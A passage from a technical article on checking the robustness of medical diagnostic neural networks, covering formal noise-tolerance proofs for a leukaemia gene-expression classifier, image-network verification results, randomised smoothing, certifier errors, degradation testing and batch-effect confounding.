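The FANNet+ results include each patient's outcome at four noise levels. The table's last column gives the probability that all five readings stay within the range, assuming independent errors and the invented standard deviation of 0.2 log2 units from the earlier example.

| Noise range | Range in log2 units | Patients whose class cannot change | Samples within the range |
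|---|---|---|---|
| ±11% | −0.17 to +0.15 | 32 of 32 | 6% |
| ±20% | −0.32 to +0.26 | 29 of 32 (91%) | 45% |
| ±30% | −0.51 to +0.38 | 27 of 32 (84%) | 84% |
| ±40% | −0.74 to +0.49 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 96% |

If real measurements vary this much, ±11% is a weak guarantee, because only one sample in 17 would stay within it. To include 95% of samples, each gene's standard deviation would have to be about 0.06 log2 units, or 4% of the reading. But the ±11% comes from the patient whose classification tolerates the least variation. For 24 of the 32 patients, the proof at ±40% would cover nearly all repeat measurements.

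The check takes under a second, so running it on every new sample would be practical. The laboratory could repeat the measurement, or issue a no-call, when a sample's tolerance is smaller than the measurement error. The check would have to use the predicted class, since the true class of a new patient is unknown.

A reading outside the proved range does not usually produce a wrong class. In her doctoral thesis, *Establishing Formal Behavioral Guarantees for Trained Neural Networks*, Naseer (2024) used a probabilistic model checker to calculate how often noise changes the class, rather than whether it ever can. The probability of a correct result was still about 0.98 at noise levels well above 11%. Most counterexamples are therefore unusual combinations of errors, although the 0.98 figure depends on how likely each combination is in a real laboratory.

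### Errors from AML to ALL

In almost all the counterexamples, noise caused the network to misclassify AML samples as ALL. The reverse was rare, even when the noise was large. The single figure of ±11% does not show this difference, because the AML samples set the limit and most ALL samples can withstand more noise. With this network, measurement error would mainly lead to patients with AML receiving drugs for ALL. An adult clinic, where AML is more common, would see more of these errors than a children's hospital.

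About 70% of the training patients had ALL, and Naseer and colleagues considered this imbalance the likely cause. A network trained on few AML patients may place the boundary between the classes too close to them. To test this, Naseer trained ten networks on all 38 patients and ten on balanced sets made by deleting randomly chosen ALL patients. The balanced networks treated both classes about equally at low noise. At higher noise the problem reversed, and they misclassified ALL patients but still classified AML patients correctly almost every time.

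Class imbalance therefore seems to be only part of the cause. The experiment is hard to interpret, because balancing the classes left fewer than 25 patients for training, and networks trained on so few can differ a lot. In a second comparison in the thesis, AML remained the more vulnerable class even after balancing. Developers who need equal protection for both classes should measure each class's tolerance separately, whatever the class proportions in the training data.

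### The gene that seemed insensitive

The researchers also used the counterexamples to identify which genes need the most precise measurement. In 2019, none of the counterexamples had a positive error on input 5, so the network seemed insensitive to readings that were too high for this gene. FANNet+ collected many more counterexamples in the same five-minute limit, and a few had a positive error on input 5. Naseer and colleagues then described the gene as only relatively insensitive.

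The 2019 article explains that the search for counterexamples was not exhaustive. A partial list of counterexamples can show that a gene is sensitive, but a pattern missing from the list may still exist. The researchers could have settled the question directly by restricting the noise on input 5 to positive values and using nuXmv to check whether any counterexample remained. A laboratory that relied on the 2019 finding might have accepted high readings of this gene too readily.

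The later counterexamples do not show that raising input 5 causes errors, since a sample with +1% noise on this gene and −40% on another may change class entirely because of the other gene. Naseer avoided this problem by adding noise to one gene at a time. For AML patients, readings of input 5 that were too low did the most harm of any gene, while readings that were too high did almost none. There was no such contrast for ALL patients.

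This pattern is expected if the classifier treats the gene's activity as evidence for AML, since a low reading would then make an AML sample look more like ALL. In that case, the developers could state the relationship as a one-direction property, like the one for CD33 in the previous section, and prove it for the whole range of readings.

### A heart disease network with almost no tolerance

Naseer and colleagues also analysed a network that predicts from 13 measurements whether a patient's blood vessels are narrowing. It has three hidden layers and 622 parameters, and it classified 36 of 42 test patients correctly. The team added noise only to the four measurements that vary continuously.

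The network's noise tolerance was below 1%. At ±2% noise, which could turn a reading of 140 into 143, five of the 36 patients could be misclassified. At ±5%, 28 patients were safe from misclassification, and at ±10%, 23 were. The network's 86% accuracy does not measure this sensitivity to noise.

Noise changed the predicted class in both directions, though more often from healthy to diseased. About 55% of the training patients had narrowing vessels, so the classes were closer to balanced than in the leukaemia data. The comparison supports the link between imbalance and bias but can't confirm it, because the two networks differ in too many other ways.

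### Between the whole percentages

The 2019 proof covers whole-number percentage errors, such as 10% and 11%, but not an error of 10.5%. For many patients, this gap makes no difference. If no hidden unit switches on or off within the noise range, the network is linear there, and its lowest margin must be at a corner of the range, where every gene is off by exactly 11%. The checker has already tested every corner, so a fractional counterexample can exist only for patients with at least one hidden unit that switches within the range.

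FANNet+ represents noise as a symbol instead of a list of values, so its proof could cover fractional noise. Naseer and colleagues published the code but do not state whether the symbol can take fractional values. Researchers could check whether the result holds for fractions by running a continuous verifier on the same network. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks also have five inputs, but nearly 100 times as many parameters. FANNet+ often failed to reach an answer about them within two hours, while Kaulen and colleagues report that the tools that solved the first of these problems in the 2025 competition took 1 to 30 seconds.

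An independent check would also guard against mistakes in the model. Naseer and colleagues compared FANNet+ with two SMT solvers, Reluplex and Marabou, on the aircraft networks. FANNet+ reported one violation that both solvers had ruled out, and the researchers concluded that FANNet+ was right. The input they give as proof has a value of 3 for the second reading, but the property applies only to values between −0.06 and 0.06. Unless this is a misprint, the solvers were right and FANNet+ had searched outside the permitted region. This does not cast direct doubt on the leukaemia result, which used a simpler setup, but the two analyses that agree on ±11% come from the same group and used the same model checker.

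### From 32 samples to new patients

A new patient may have a lower tolerance than any of the 32 in the proof. If new patients resemble the test patients, the chance of this for the next correctly classified patient is at most 1 in 33, or 3%. Among 1,000 such patients, about 30 could change class at ±11% or less.

The classifier misclassified two of the 34 test patients without added noise, and the tolerance figure excludes them. At ±11% noise, 32 of the 34 patients are therefore both correctly classified and safe, a share with the same confidence interval as the accuracy. At ±40%, the share is 24 of 34, or 71%.

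The model begins with the raw gene readings and ends with the class. It includes standardisation, so the proof covers the effect of noise on that step, but only with the stored mean and standard deviation. The model leaves out everything before the raw readings, including the choice of genes, the sample, the RNA extraction and the processing of the microarray image. Errors in these steps affect the class only through the readings, so the proof covers them as long as each reading is within 11% of its correct value. A laboratory that uses RNA sequencing would need a new network and so a new proof.

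Percentages may also be the wrong way to describe the noise. At ±11%, a reading of 20 can change by only about 2 units, but a scanner's background signal does not shrink with the reading. Naseer tried the more common approach of scaling every input to between 0 and 1, then adding the same amount of noise to each. The classifier's tolerance was then below 0.01, the smallest step she tested. For a gene with readings up to 10,000, that step is 100 units, or 1% of the highest reading but 20% of a reading of 500.

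She argues that percentage noise is more realistic when the inputs have such different ranges. This seems right for high readings, but a laboratory's errors probably combine a percentage of the reading with a fixed amount. The laboratory can estimate both from replicate measurements.

### Later verification

Little formal verification of gene-expression classifiers seems to have followed. The closest later work uses other medical data. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes a breast cancer classifier with four layers of 32 units, which correctly classified 95.61% of test cases in the Wisconsin dataset. The researchers used Marabou to search for sets of hidden units whose on or off states guarantee that the network gives a particular class, whatever the other units do. They found patterns of 42 units for one class and 45 for the other.

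A proof of this kind applies to any sample whose units match a proved pattern, not only to samples in a box around a known patient. A laboratory could run the network once on a new sample and check for a match. A match guarantees that the network gives the class linked to that pattern, but the class can still be wrong if the network has learned the wrong boundary. Because the leukaemia network has only 20 hidden units, a verifier could probably find such patterns quickly.

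## Verifying larger networks for medical images

A chest X-ray classifier takes tens of thousands of pixels as input and usually has millions of parameters, far more than the leukaemia network. Verifiers can now prove local robustness for some networks of that size, but mostly against small changes to everyday photographs. The 2025 verification competition included no medical images. Developers of a diagnostic image classifier therefore have to work out which image changes matter, whether a verifier can cover them, and how far to trust the result.

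### What verifiers could prove in 2025

Seven tools competed on 25 benchmarks, which are sets of related verification problems. Kaulen and colleagues report that the best tools all combined bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors. The table shows the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, on six of the image benchmarks.

| Images | Parameters | Input values | Problems | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
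|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| Small photographs, transformer networks (CIFAR-10) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Full-size photographs (ImageNet) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,300 | 45 | 0 | 43 | 2 |
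| Indoor scenes, camera movement | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 94 | 5 | 1 |

Network size does not reliably predict how hard a proof will be. The largest network has one of the best results, probably because some of its 18 problems allow only one or a few pixels to change. The shares are also not typical of ordinary images. For the three benchmarks of small photographs, the organisers made the problems harder by removing images that a simple method could already verify. For the transformer networks, they also removed images for which an attack program found a counterexample, which explains the zero.

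One of the CIFAR-100 networks is almost identical to the standard ResNet-18, the design that Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao tested on colorectal tissue. So verifiers can handle an architecture that medical researchers use, but only on images of 32 × 32 pixels. A greyscale X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels has 16 times as many input values, and each one adds uncertainty that the verifier must carry through the network.

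Many of the networks were also unusual because their developers had trained them to make proofs easier, which can reduce accuracy. The two transformer networks correctly classified just 60% and 62% of unaltered photographs, although there were only ten classes. A hospital would not accept accuracy that low in exchange for a proof. On another benchmark, which included both ordinarily trained networks and networks trained for robustness, α,β-CROWN proved 22 of 180 problems and found counterexamples for 131.

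The competition's only medical task used text. A small network had to recognise a type of question to a medical chatbot regardless of wording. This task and a similar one about whether a chatbot is human gave 1,080 problems in total. α,β-CROWN solved them all, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples.

*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of one of the competing tools. The new version accepts video and three-dimensional images, the format of CT and MRI scans. It was tested on a network that classifies handwritten digits in four-frame videos. For 7 of 10 videos, it proved the classification robust when every pixel could change by up to 3/255 of the brightness range, taking about 36 seconds each. It left the other three undecided. The tool cannot yet handle attention, the main component of transformer networks, and the paper describes its tests as demonstrations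 of feasibility.

NNV3 can also check whether small changes to a network's parameters, such as rounding them to fit the network on a portable device, could alter its output. For a digit classifier, it proved that rounding one layer to 8 bits could not change the predicted class of 69 out of 100 images, while an earlier method proved this for 13.

### Choosing the changes to allow

Most verification problems for images let every pixel change independently by up to a fixed amount. This makes verification easier but matches few of the changes that occur in medical images.

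Suppose a scan comes out 5% brighter than usual, so that a pixel with the value 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, rises to 210. A proof that allows each pixel to change by 1, as in the transformer benchmark, doesn't cover this scan. Allowing changes of 13 would cover it. But like the box of gene readings, this range would also include combinations that almost never occur, and the network would probably fail on one of them.

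Developers can instead describe the change with a few numbers. For brightness and contrast:

x′ᵢ = (1 + a)xᵢ + b

Here xᵢ is the original value of pixel i, a changes the contrast and b changes the brightness. Developers add a layer before the network that computes the altered image from a and b. The patient's pixels are constants in this layer, so each output is a weighted sum of a and b. The network to verify then has only two inputs, so the verifier can divide the ranges of a and b into smaller boxes. If pixel values must be clipped to the brightness scale, a few ReLU units per pixel can do this.

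In MRI, the coils that receive the signal are more sensitive in some places than in others, which leaves one part of the image brighter. Radiologists call this smooth pattern a bias field. If uᵢ and vᵢ are the pixel's horizontal and vertical position, a simple model is:

x′ᵢ = xᵢ(1 + c₀ + c₁uᵢ + c₂vᵢ + c₃uᵢ² + c₄uᵢvᵢ + …)

With all terms up to the third power there are ten coefficients, so the verifier has ten inputs. An earlier competition used bias fields on small photographs, and one of the 2025 benchmarks reused some of those problems. Blur takes only one input, t, which sets how much of a fully blurred copy is mixed into the original image: x′ = (1 − t)x + t × blur(x).

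The limits on a, b, t and the coefficients should come from measurements, as they do for gene expression. Scanning the same object repeatedly on several machines would show how far brightness and bias fields vary. The proof covers only the distortions the model describes, so it would not apply to a scanner that distorts images in some other way.

The camera-movement benchmark captures little of the realistic change it is based on. The permitted movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres along one axis, while a patient's breathing moves the chest much further. The benchmark also replaces each movement with a separate range for every pixel, so verification no longer accounts for the pixels moving together.

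When no formula describes a change to an image, developers can train a second network to generate altered images and verify the two networks as one. In the competition, α,β-CROWN did this for slanted handwritten digits, proving 65 of 72 problems and finding counterexamples for the other seven. Such a proof covers only the images that the generating network can produce.

A few dead detector elements call for a different kind of limit, where only a fixed number of pixels can change but each can take any value. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for small images. Even a 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion possible sets of five pixels. To avoid checking each set, the program uses linear relaxation to estimate how much each pixel could lower the margin, then adds up the five largest reductions.

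For example, if the margin is 1.0 and the five largest reductions are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the bound is −0.1, which is too low to prove robustness. The program then splits the problem into branches. One branch might require at least two of the five altered pixels to come from a group whose largest reductions are 0.04 and 0.03. The largest total reduction in that branch is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.97, so the margin stays positive and the branch is verified. The program goes on splitting the remaining cases and passes the last ones to a mixed-integer solver.

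With five altered pixels, it proved 87.2% of the candidate problems on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, while the best earlier tool proved 42.5% and 61.4%. The images were digits, clothes and small photographs. An X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels has about a billion times as many sets of five pixels as one of the digit images. A pacemaker wire or a skin marker covers hundreds of neighbouring pixels, so a proof for five altered pixels would not apply to it.

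### When a counterexample is not an error

A verifier reports a counterexample whenever the predicted class changes, even if an expert might agree with the new class. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, give the example of a handwritten 0 that also looks like a 6 after the permitted changes. If the network then answers 6, it breaks the robustness rule, but a person would not consider the answer a mistake. Counting such cases as failures makes a network look less trustworthy than it is.

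They checked the counterexamples for one digit classifier by hand. By their counts, 79 of 695 (11%) had a class that a person could accept, as did 35 of 615 (6%) for a classifier of small photographs. The objection is therefore correct, but about nine in ten counterexamples were real errors.

Their remedy is to change the property being verified. Nine other networks classify the original image, and any class that at least three of them choose counts as acceptable. The verifier then searches for an altered image that the classifier assigns to any other class. For the same digit classifier, the number of images with a proof rose from 294 to 307, and only 22 of the 682 remaining counterexamples were debatable.

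In medicine, several doctors reading the scan, rather than other networks, should decide the set of acceptable classes, because networks trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. Accepting more than one class suits a disease with many grades, where experts often differ by one grade. But IDx-DR refers patients to a specialist when their retinopathy is more than mild, so accepting both grades at that boundary would remove the check where it affects treatment. With only two classes, accepting both leaves nothing to prove. Many clinical counterexamples also involve no real doubt about the diagnosis, such as when a faint change in brightness makes a network miss a collapsed lung.

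### Randomised smoothing

When a network is too large for a verifier, developers can use randomised smoothing, which builds a new classifier that takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the standard form of this method in 2019. It needs only the network's predictions, so it can be applied to networks of any design or size.

1. Choose a noise level σ, such as 0.25 for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.
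2. Make a small batch of copies of the patient's image. Add to each pixel of each copy a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Run the network on the copies. The class with the most votes becomes the candidate.
4. Repeat with a larger, separate batch, and count the candidate's votes.
5. Calculate a lower confidence limit, p, for the candidate's true share of the votes. If p is 0.5 or less, issue a no-call.
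6. Otherwise report the candidate with the certified radius R.

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

A share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 copies get the candidate class. At 99.9% confidence, the true share of copies that get this class is at least 97.6%. Φ⁻¹(0.976) is 1.98, so R = 0.25 × 1.98 = 0.49. The size of a change to the image is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, and no change smaller than 0.49 can alter the winner of the vote.

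The formula follows from the worst possible arrangement of the votes. The noisy copies form a cloud that is centred on the patient's image and moves with it. The candidate loses votes fastest if all the copies that vote against it lie beyond a flat boundary directly in the path of the movement. If the candidate has 97.6% of the votes, this boundary is 1.98 standard deviations from the centre. The candidate's share falls to 50% only when the centre reaches the boundary, after a movement of 0.49.

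This radius is small for a medical image. A single pixel could change by almost half of the brightness range, but if all 50,176 pixels become brighter at once, each can change by only 0.49/224 = 0.0022, or about half a grey level out of 255. More copies help little, since even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives a radius of only 0.95. A higher σ gives a larger radius but can hide small findings, which makes the classifier less accurate.

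The guarantee is also probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, an unlucky set of noisy copies can produce a false certificate for up to one image in 1,000. A hospital that certifies 10,000 scans a year should expect up to ten such cases, though the diagnoses may still be right. The certificate covers the vote over the noisy copies, not the original network, so the hospital has to run the network on all the copies for every patient.

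NNV3 has a different sampling method for problems where exact proofs are out of reach. It trains a simpler model to approximate the network, measures the approximation's errors on random samples from the permitted changes, and widens the predicted range of outputs to allow for them. With 9,230 samples, of which one may fall outside the range, the method gives 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of random changes produce an output within it. The earlier figure of 473 patients with one error comes from the same calculation at lower levels of confidence. A rare change that alters the class could still exist, whereas randomised smoothing rules out every such change within its radius.

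Tumlin and colleagues confirmed three properties of an object detector in this way, in about two minutes each. They also describe applying the method to large networks that outline the lungs on chest X-rays, one of the few uses of these tools on medical images. They don't report the share of X-rays on which the outline is stable, so their work shows that the method can run on such networks, but not how robust the networks are.

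### Ten networks with the same accuracy

The random seed sets a network's starting parameters and the order of its training images, so training with two different seeds gives two different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to classify handwritten digits, with the same design and data but different seeds. The networks' accuracies were almost equal, with a mean of 99.468% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. The verifier α,β-CROWN then had five minutes per image to prove each network robust on 100 test images. When pixels could change by up to 0.007, it succeeded for 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

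They repeated the experiment with images of the surface of Mars, where the network had to detect frost. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the permitted change. Results on digits and Mars images don't show how large the effect is for medical scans. Still, 11 earlier articles that Le and Cao surveyed reported improvements of at most 9.85 points without confidence intervals, so some of those improvements may be due to chance.

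The 28.9-point figure may exaggerate the differences between the digit classifiers. The average share of images with a proof fell from 81.6% to 22.3% when the permitted change rose from 0.006 to 0.008, about 30 points for each 0.001. Networks whose noise tolerance differed by 0.001, about a seventh of the permitted change, could therefore differ by 30 points in this test. Images that the verifier left undecided also counted as failures, so part of the variation may reflect how easy the networks are to verify.

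A proof for one patient's image is valid for the network it was made for, whatever random seed was used in training. But the share of patients with a proof can change a lot when the manufacturer retrains the network, even if accuracy stays the same. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat the verification after every retraining.

Training ten networks and choosing the one with the most proofs may not solve the problem either. Le and Cao divided the 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' results on each. The correlation between the halves was about 0.96 for digits but as low as 0.31 for Mars images, so a network that looked best on one half of the Mars images was often ordinary on the other. Developers who choose a network this way should report its robustness on images not used to choose it.

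### Rounding and programming errors

Because of rounding, some counterexamples in the 2025 competition changed the class on one computer but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice. Under strict scoring, they accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on their own computer, and under tolerant scoring they allowed a difference of 0.000001.

Switching from strict to tolerant scoring raised the number of wrong answers in the main part of the competition from 0 to 19 for NNV, from 2 to 20 for CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN had none under either. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported that 190 of 200 images were safe, but α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 images received both answers. NNV came first on this benchmark under strict scoring and last under tolerant scoring. Its sampling method may have produced the disputed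 safe answers, so anyone who receives a certificate should ask whether it comes from a proof or from samples.

Rounding does not explain every wrong answer. In one benchmark of 50 problems, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample, NeuralSAT reported 12 as proved and CORA reported 18. Le and Cao also cite a benchmark aimed at rounding errors, on which 3% of the tools' answers were wrong.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, found both kinds of error in a certifier by Leino and colleagues. This program calculates once how fast the margin can change as the input moves, and then certifies any input whose margin is large enough. In the two-input network from the section on formal verification, the margin can change by at most 2 for each unit of distance, so the classification of a patient with a margin of 1.2 cannot change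 within a distance of 0.6.

If the certifier underestimates the rate of change, it certifies inputs that are not robust. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the parameters of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the classifier's answers essentially unchanged. Because of a programming error, the certifier calculated far too low a rate. It reported that the network was correct and robust for 98.42% of 10,000 test images, but the researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. A separate rounding problem made the rate exactly 0 for networks with very small parameters, so the certifier treated every change as safe.

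Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof that the code meets its specification. It calculates with exact fractions, so rounding cannot affect the certificate itself, though they acknowledge that some rounding problems remain. For other tools, a hospital or regulator can ask the manufacturer to confirm a sample of the proofs with a second, independently written verifier. The manufacturer can also raise the threshold for the lowest proved margin from 0 to a small number that exceeds the differences in output between the computer that made the proof and the one in the clinic.

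## Testing on degraded inputs, new laboratories and new patients

Even a correct proof covers only the input changes that the developers described. A new technician, a thawed sample or an unusual form of the disease can alter the readings in other ways, so developers also have to test. It makes sense to start with the cheapest tests, degrading existing samples on a computer, and then to try the classifier on new batches, on new hospitals and finally on new patients as they arrive. If developers repair the classifier after a failure, they need fresh samples for the next test, because results on the samples that guided the repair will overestimate its performance.

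### Degrading gene-expression samples

Developers can simulate degradation in samples with a known diagnosis, so any change in the result comes from the degradation. For a gene-expression classifier, they can dilute the tumour signal, lower the read count, remove genes and change the platform.

Researchers dilute the signal by mixing a tumour's data with data from healthy cells. *Molecular and pharmacological modulators of the tumor immune contexture* describes a method developed for a program that estimates which cells a tumour contains. The researchers mixed RNA reads from a breast cancer cell line with reads from immune cells at 11 levels of purity, from 0% to 100% tumour, with 100 different immune mixtures at each level. For a leukaemia classifier, the healthy reads would come from normal marrow.

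Developers have to mix the raw readings, not their logarithms. In the earlier example, marrow with 40% leukaemia cells gives a reading of 460. Averaging the logarithms in the same proportions gives 251, which exaggerates the loss of signal.

Tests that look equally good on pure samples can perform differently on diluted ones. *CG>TG mutation frequency as negative predictor of homologous recombination deficiency* compares two DNA-based tests for a fault in DNA repair, using 20 ovarian tumours with the fault and 20 without. The table gives each test's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), which would be 50% for guessing.

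| Tumour purity | CG>TG mutation frequency | HRDsum score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 88% |
| 40% | 84% | 74% |
| 20% | 92% | 75% |
| 10% | 82% | 55% |
| 5% | 74% | 50% |

The first test scored higher at 20% purity than at 60%, which is probably chance, since there were only 40 tumours.

Evidence from undiluted samples is mixed. *The machine‐learning classifier ALLCatchR2 identifies 20 T‐ALL subtypes across cohorts* (Beder, Wolgast and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that assigns T-cell leukaemias to subtypes by gene expression. Samples it left unclassified had a median of 69% leukaemia cells, compared with 83% for those it classified with high confidence. But in *Transcriptome profiling of pediatric extracranial solid tumors and lymphomas*, purity was unrelated to accuracy. Undiluted samples of different purity also come from different patients, whereas dilution changes only the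 purity.

To lower the read count, the program keeps each read with a fixed probability, as in *scMatch*, a tool for labelling single cells. Going from 40 million reads to 10 million requires a probability of 0.25. A gene with 200 reads then keeps about 50, usually between 38 and 62. A gene with 8 reads keeps 2 on average, and has a 10% chance of keeping none (0.75⁸). Because the result is random, *scMatch* repeated the procedure ten times for each table of counts. Running the test at several read counts shows where the predicted class starts to change, and the laboratory can reject samples below that level. The test overstates how well the classifier handles old samples, because it thins all genes evenly, while decay removes some genes' RNA faster than others'.

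Removing a gene means replacing its value with another, such as the gene's average in the training data. The leukaemia network uses five genes, so its developers could test all 5 ways to remove one and all 10 ways to remove two. A network with so few inputs would probably perform badly with genes missing.

Larger networks can learn to work with missing data. *crossNN is an explainable framework for cross-platform DNA methylation-based classification of tumors* (Yuan, Jugas and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on chemical marks at 366,263 positions in the DNA. Its input was 1 for a marked position, −1 for an unmarked one and 0 for a missing one, and a random 99.75% of positions were hidden during training. The network stayed accurate on tumours with data for as few as 0.5% of the positions, or about 1,800.

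Computer simulation cannot convincingly reproduce a change of platform, so developers should measure the same samples on both the old and new platforms. Yuan and colleagues tested their network on 2,090 brain tumours measured on seven platforms. It identified the correct tumour family for 97.9% of tumours measured on the type of microarray used in training, and for 89.5% of those measured by targeted sequencing. The tumours differed from platform to platform, so differences between patients may explain part of this gap.

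The network's scores also changed with the platform. Yuan and colleagues set a cutoff of 0.4 for microarrays and 0.2 for sequencing. They apparently chose these cutoffs using the same tumours on which they then reported a precision of 99%, so that figure may be slightly high. A laboratory that kept the microarray cutoff after switching to sequencing would issue many more no-calls.

### Probabilistic robustness of image classifiers

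For images, developers apply blur, noise, changes of brightness or colour, and heavy file compression. They can summarise the results as probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that the class is still right after a random change:

R(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here x is the original image, y its true class and f the classifier. The change δ comes from a stated distribution and is no larger than a stated limit. To estimate R, developers make many altered copies of each test image, calculate the share that the classifier gets right, and average these shares over all the test images.

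Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on degraded copies of the colorectal tissue images in the PathMNIST dataset. ResNet-18 correctly classified 90.68% of the unaltered images, but only about 40% of the motion-blurred copies and 66% of the defocused ones.

| Change | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.20% | 40.74% |
| Defocus | 66.03% | 72.32% |
| Brightness, one direction | 62.84% | 67.91% |
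| Brightness, other direction | 76.83% | 77.03% |
| Colour saturation | 77.03% | 76.89% |

The study tested only two networks on one dataset. The researchers adapted the image changes from general computer vision rather than from measurements on microscopes, so the 40% accuracy is not an estimate for a laboratory whose images are slightly blurred. The article also defines its measure inconsistently. The formula gives the probability of predicting the true class, while the text describes the probability that the prediction stays unchanged. Only the first can be compared directly with the 90.68%.

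Average accuracy also doesn't show how the failures are spread over patients. At 66%, the network might classify each image correctly about two times out of three, in which case taking several pictures would help. Or it might always be right about two thirds of the images and always wrong about the rest, in which case new pictures with the same fault would not help.

Corruption tests do not show which part of an image a network relies on. In *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis* (2026), networks trained on 20 × 20 pixel cut-outs of PathMNIST images reached 82% to 90% accuracy, compared with up to 98.72% for whole images. The paper suggests that the networks may rely on cues with no medical meaning. The evidence for this is weak, because a corner of a tissue image still shows tissue. The same test would be more informative on chest X-rays, where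 a corner outside the body should contain no information about the lungs.

### Adversarial testing

An adversarial test searches for the most harmful change within the limits instead of drawing one at random. The search program usually uses the network's parameters to calculate which small changes would lower the score of the correct class, then applies them step by step. A failed search does not prove that no harmful change exists, as the handwritten eight showed, but a successful one finds a real counterexample in much less time than a verifier needs.

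*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) describes separate tests of medical image networks on ordinary corruptions and on adversarial changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. It points out that a feature that tiny adversarial changes can destroy may still survive blur or noise. Developers therefore should not substitute one test for the other.

Adversarial changes almost never happen by accident, so they matter most where somebody gains from a wrong result. A clinic that earns money from each treatment could make healthy scans look diseased. A company testing a drug could push borderline patients into or out of a trial. A patient might want a diagnosis to obtain benefits, or might want to hide one from an insurer. An intruder in a hospital network could alter scans to extort money. Many of these people would find it easier to swap the whole image or falsify the report.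 The risk is highest when the software's result triggers a payment or treatment without a doctor looking at the image. Gene-expression data offer fewer opportunities, since someone would normally have to change the data file after the laboratory measures the sample.

### Worst case or average case

Researchers disagree about whether to measure robustness by the worst permitted change to an input or the average one. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao prefer the average, because worst-case images may have little to do with medical practice. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), in which researchers evaluate their own network, also treats realistic corruptions as the more relevant test for deployment. The two measures can differ widely. The proof for the leukaemia network fails just above 11% noise, but the network is still almost always right at much higher noise levels.

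A classifier's average performance on changed inputs depends on how likely each change is, which developers often have to guess. The average can also hide persistent faults. An out-of-focus microscope blurs every patient's images until somebody repairs it, so the average over all laboratories is a poor guide to performance for that laboratory's patients. A worst-case test needs only limits on how much the input can change, not probabilities, and it also covers deliberate manipulation. However, a network can fail the test because of a change that would never occur.

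An image passes the worst-case test only if the network classifies every permitted copy correctly, so for the same set of changes, the share of images that pass cannot exceed the average-case accuracy. ResNet-18 is therefore inadequate under this amount of motion blur by either measure. The choice of measure matters for networks that do well on average. If the probability of a correct result is 99.9%, a hospital with 100,000 such scans a year should still expect about 100 errors.

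For accidental variation, average performance seems a better basis for judging a classifier than worst-case performance, provided that the distribution of the variation comes from repeated measurements. Worst-case tests or proofs are worth the extra effort if someone could profit from manipulating the input, or if no one would notice a wrong result before treatment.

### Holding out whole batches

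Developers usually test a classifier on a random subset of their samples. Because these come from the same batches as the training samples, the classifier can score well by recognising the batch. For example, if a laboratory measured most of its cancer samples in spring and most of its healthy samples in autumn, any difference in reagents between the seasons would help the classifier tell the two groups apart, but only in that dataset. *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates* (Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi, 2014) examined how such confounding distorts accuracy estimates from cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used in turn for testing and the rest for training.

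*Simpler predictive models provide higher accuracy for ovarian cancer detection* describes a suspected case. A blood test for ovarian cancer had done worse on validation data than on the data used to develop it, so the researchers went through the published data and code. They found 85 samples whose sample numbers began with different letters from those of the other 394. Several of the test's DNA measurements were lower in these 85.

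Accuracy can fall sharply when a classifier is tested on batches left out of training. According to *MorphoHELM* (2026), early work on a large set of images of laboratory cells, not patients, reported an accuracy above 80% at recognising which gene researchers had altered in the cells. Accuracy on held-out batches was around 40%.

A good model for the design is a study of a blood test for cancer by Stackpole, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Cost-effective methylome sequencing of cell-free DNA for accurately detecting and locating cancer*. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and chemical marks on the fragments can reveal a tumour. The researchers tested 217 patients with colon, liver, lung or stomach cancer and 191 people without cancer. Their classifier combined two simpler methods than a neural network, but the test design would suit any classifier:

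1. They defined a batch as the samples that the laboratory had prepared and sequenced together, which gave 19 batches.
2. They trained on 16 batches and tested on the other three, and repeated this 15 times so that every batch was in a test set at least once.
3. Some samples had been through sequencing twice, in two batches. When such a sample was in the test set, they removed all samples from both batches from training.
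4. For comparison, they also split the samples at random, with the same numbers for training and testing and the same mix of ages and cancer types.

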